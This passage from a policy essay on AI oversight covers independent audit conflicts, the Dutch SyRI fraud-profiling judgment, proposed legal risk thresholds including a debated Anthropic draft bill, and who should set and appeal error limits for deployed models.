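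New laws will make outside checks more common without fully removing the conflict of interest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A company that commissions its own audit can still look for a lenient auditor. California passed one law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. A regulator could go further by randomly assigning evaluators from such a registry, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing a particular client.

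An evaluation can reveal a real fault even if it also helps the AI company. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping these companies, but that isn't a good reason to stop evaluating. The choice of what to test is a more serious problem for affected communities. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. For example, even an impartial evaluator would miss that the benefits chatbot leaves out appeal deadlines if they tested it only for help with bioweapons.

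### The SyRI judgment

A court can bind a government that would ignore a mediator or a panel. SyRI, the Dutch government's profiling system, combined different agencies' data on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to pick out people for fraud investigations. A group of civil rights organisations sued the state in early 2018 (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI immediately.

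The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. It then considered Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires a fair balance between an intrusion and the public interest it serves. The government had kept SyRI's risk models secret, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection if the models were published. The judges found that the legislation was too hard to understand and verify, and had too few privacy safeguards.

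The organisations therefore won without having to prove how often SyRI was wrong. This is encouraging for communities that can't get a model's test results, because a court may hold the secrecy itself against the government. The judgment is less useful to communities that have the results and think the threshold is too loose, because it set no limit on wrong flags.

The judgment did not rule out similar systems either. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, expected the government to build a more transparent version of much the same system. That April, the government introduced a bill on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI". But the judgment also affected organizations outside the case, which a mediated agreement would not have done. The tax authority and the employee insurance agency responded by reviewing their own fraud detection systems.

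The case also shows how much harm can occur before a court rules. The judgment came about two years after the claim, and the government had been cross-referencing the data since 2014. Five municipalities had asked for SyRI projects but only two went ahead, and the newspaper de Volkskrant found in 2019 that the projects had detected no new fraud. A regulator that required evidence of benefit before launch might have spared whole neighbourhoods the scrutiny.

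### Proposals to put thresholds in law

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). The Paris summit produced none. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among several kinds of stakeholder, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

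Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), and third-party audits before release were among the three best-supported of 27 measures. But an auditor can apply a threshold that the developer chose, so experts who support audits don't necessarily want to take that choice away from developers.

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the US Senate calling for government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. The organisations argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents. Their letter concentrates on catastrophic risks and does not say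 how affected people would influence the standards.

A month later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers deaths and serious injuries and counts only the harm from a single incident.

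The threshold sets how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A 10% chance of killing 60 people means six expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance of killing a million means 100. The definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a court would have to decide whether the second risk was large enough to count.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, who could certify themselves. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode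 objected that the draft bill does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthropic's fullest response came from Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, in a statement included in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the 50-person threshold came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but thought the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also said that the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on overriding state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly supports a power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against misuse.

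Mowshowitz replied that a catastrophe may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. This is a good argument for a brief emergency suspension, but Anthropic's worry also has some basis. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A short suspension that expired unless a court renewed it would address both concerns.

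Most affected communities would gain nothing from the blocking power, even with a lower threshold. If a chatbot's omissions cost 5,000 claimants €300 each, the total loss would be €1.5 million, spread over thousands of separate conversations. The draft would leave civil rights and child safety laws in place, so people complaining of discrimination would still have to rely mainly on those laws.

### Who should have the last word

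The developer's obvious qualification is that it knows the model best. It can also correct a fault within days, while a regulator may take months to understand it. A White House official similarly told Curi that companies have the most expertise. If customers know the error rates and can easily go elsewhere, a company that sets a poor threshold will lose them.

The developer profits from a pass, and the people harmed by the model's errors are often not its customers. A benefits claimant can't switch to another city's chatbot, and a man whose photograph is in a police database can't choose which software the police use to search it. The developer's expertise helps it predict how many wrong matches there will be, but gives it no special authority to decide how many that man should have to accept. Giving the developer the final say is easiest to defend for products like a mole-checking app,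 whose buyers bear most of the risk themselves.

Affected people could instead have a veto. People who can't refuse a model individually could at least refuse it together, and the deployer would have to offer terms that the community could accept. Development finance has a precedent, since IFC requires companies to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples for some projects, such as those that would relocate them from their traditional land. A community can give this consent even if some members disagree.

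A veto becomes much harder to justify when two affected communities want opposite things. Suppose a city wants to use cameras to find missing people and violent suspects. Residents who often walk past the cameras will accept at most one false alert per 10,000 faces. Families of missing people want the system to find at least 80% of the people on the list. The table shows the model's performance, using invented figures.

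| Decision threshold | Listed people found | False alerts per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 8 |
| 0.85 | 82% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.8 |

No row satisfies both groups. If each has a veto, the city gets no cameras, which suits the residents much better than the families. Restricting the veto to people harmed by the model's errors would not help, since false positives harm the residents and false negatives harm the families.

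A veto therefore favours whoever is more comfortable with the existing situation, which may also be unfair. This effect grows as more groups hold a veto. If ten groups each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a model, the chance of all ten accepting it would be only 11%. A power to delay would reduce this effect. The residents could suspend the cameras until the city council had published a reply to their objections and voted, but could not block them forever.

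Public authorities can weigh the residents' claims against the families' and make a decision that binds both, and voters can remove elected officials who choose badly. About three in four Californians said in a 2026 survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, Lost Coast Outpost reports, but this doesn't show that they trust the government to choose the threshold.

The main difficulty is that public authorities often deploy the models themselves. A police force that sets its own limit on false alerts has much the same conflict of interest as a company. Elected majorities can also vote for a model whose errors fall almost entirely on a minority. A public body other than the one deploying the model should therefore set the limit, publish the error rates for each group, and explain to the worst-affected group why it should have to accept its error rate. Courts could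 still stop a majority from violating that group's rights.

With those protections, public authorities have the best claim to make the final decision on models that people can't avoid, because only they, of the three, answer to both the residents and the families. The developer would still decide how to meet the limit, and independent testers would check whether it had. Affected people should be able to start the process themselves, because an authority that uses the model has little reason to reopen its own decision.

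### Using the model during an appeal

Whoever decides, the losing side should be able to appeal on substance as well as procedure. Standards bodies often don't guarantee appeals on substance. Both sides also need to know in advance whether the model will stay in use during an appeal. If a model wrongly flags 30 people a month and the appeal takes six months, there will have been 180 wrong flags by the time the community wins. But if a screening model catches five melanomas a month that doctors would have missed, suspending it for six months would mean 30 missed or late diagnoses.

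For a new model, the safer default is usually to wait for the appeal decision, because people keep the service they already have. For a model already in use, the appeal body should compare the harms of continuing and stopping, and give most weight to irreversible harms. It may also find a temporary compromise, such as letting a city keep using a fraud model if a caseworker approves each investigation without seeing the model's score.

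Appeals also need a deadline and a limit on repetition. Otherwise, a developer with a large legal budget could keep a failed model in use by appealing repeatedly, and a determined opponent could keep a good model out of use the same way. After a final decision, either side should need something new to reopen the case, such as a changed model or test results that the decider had not seen.
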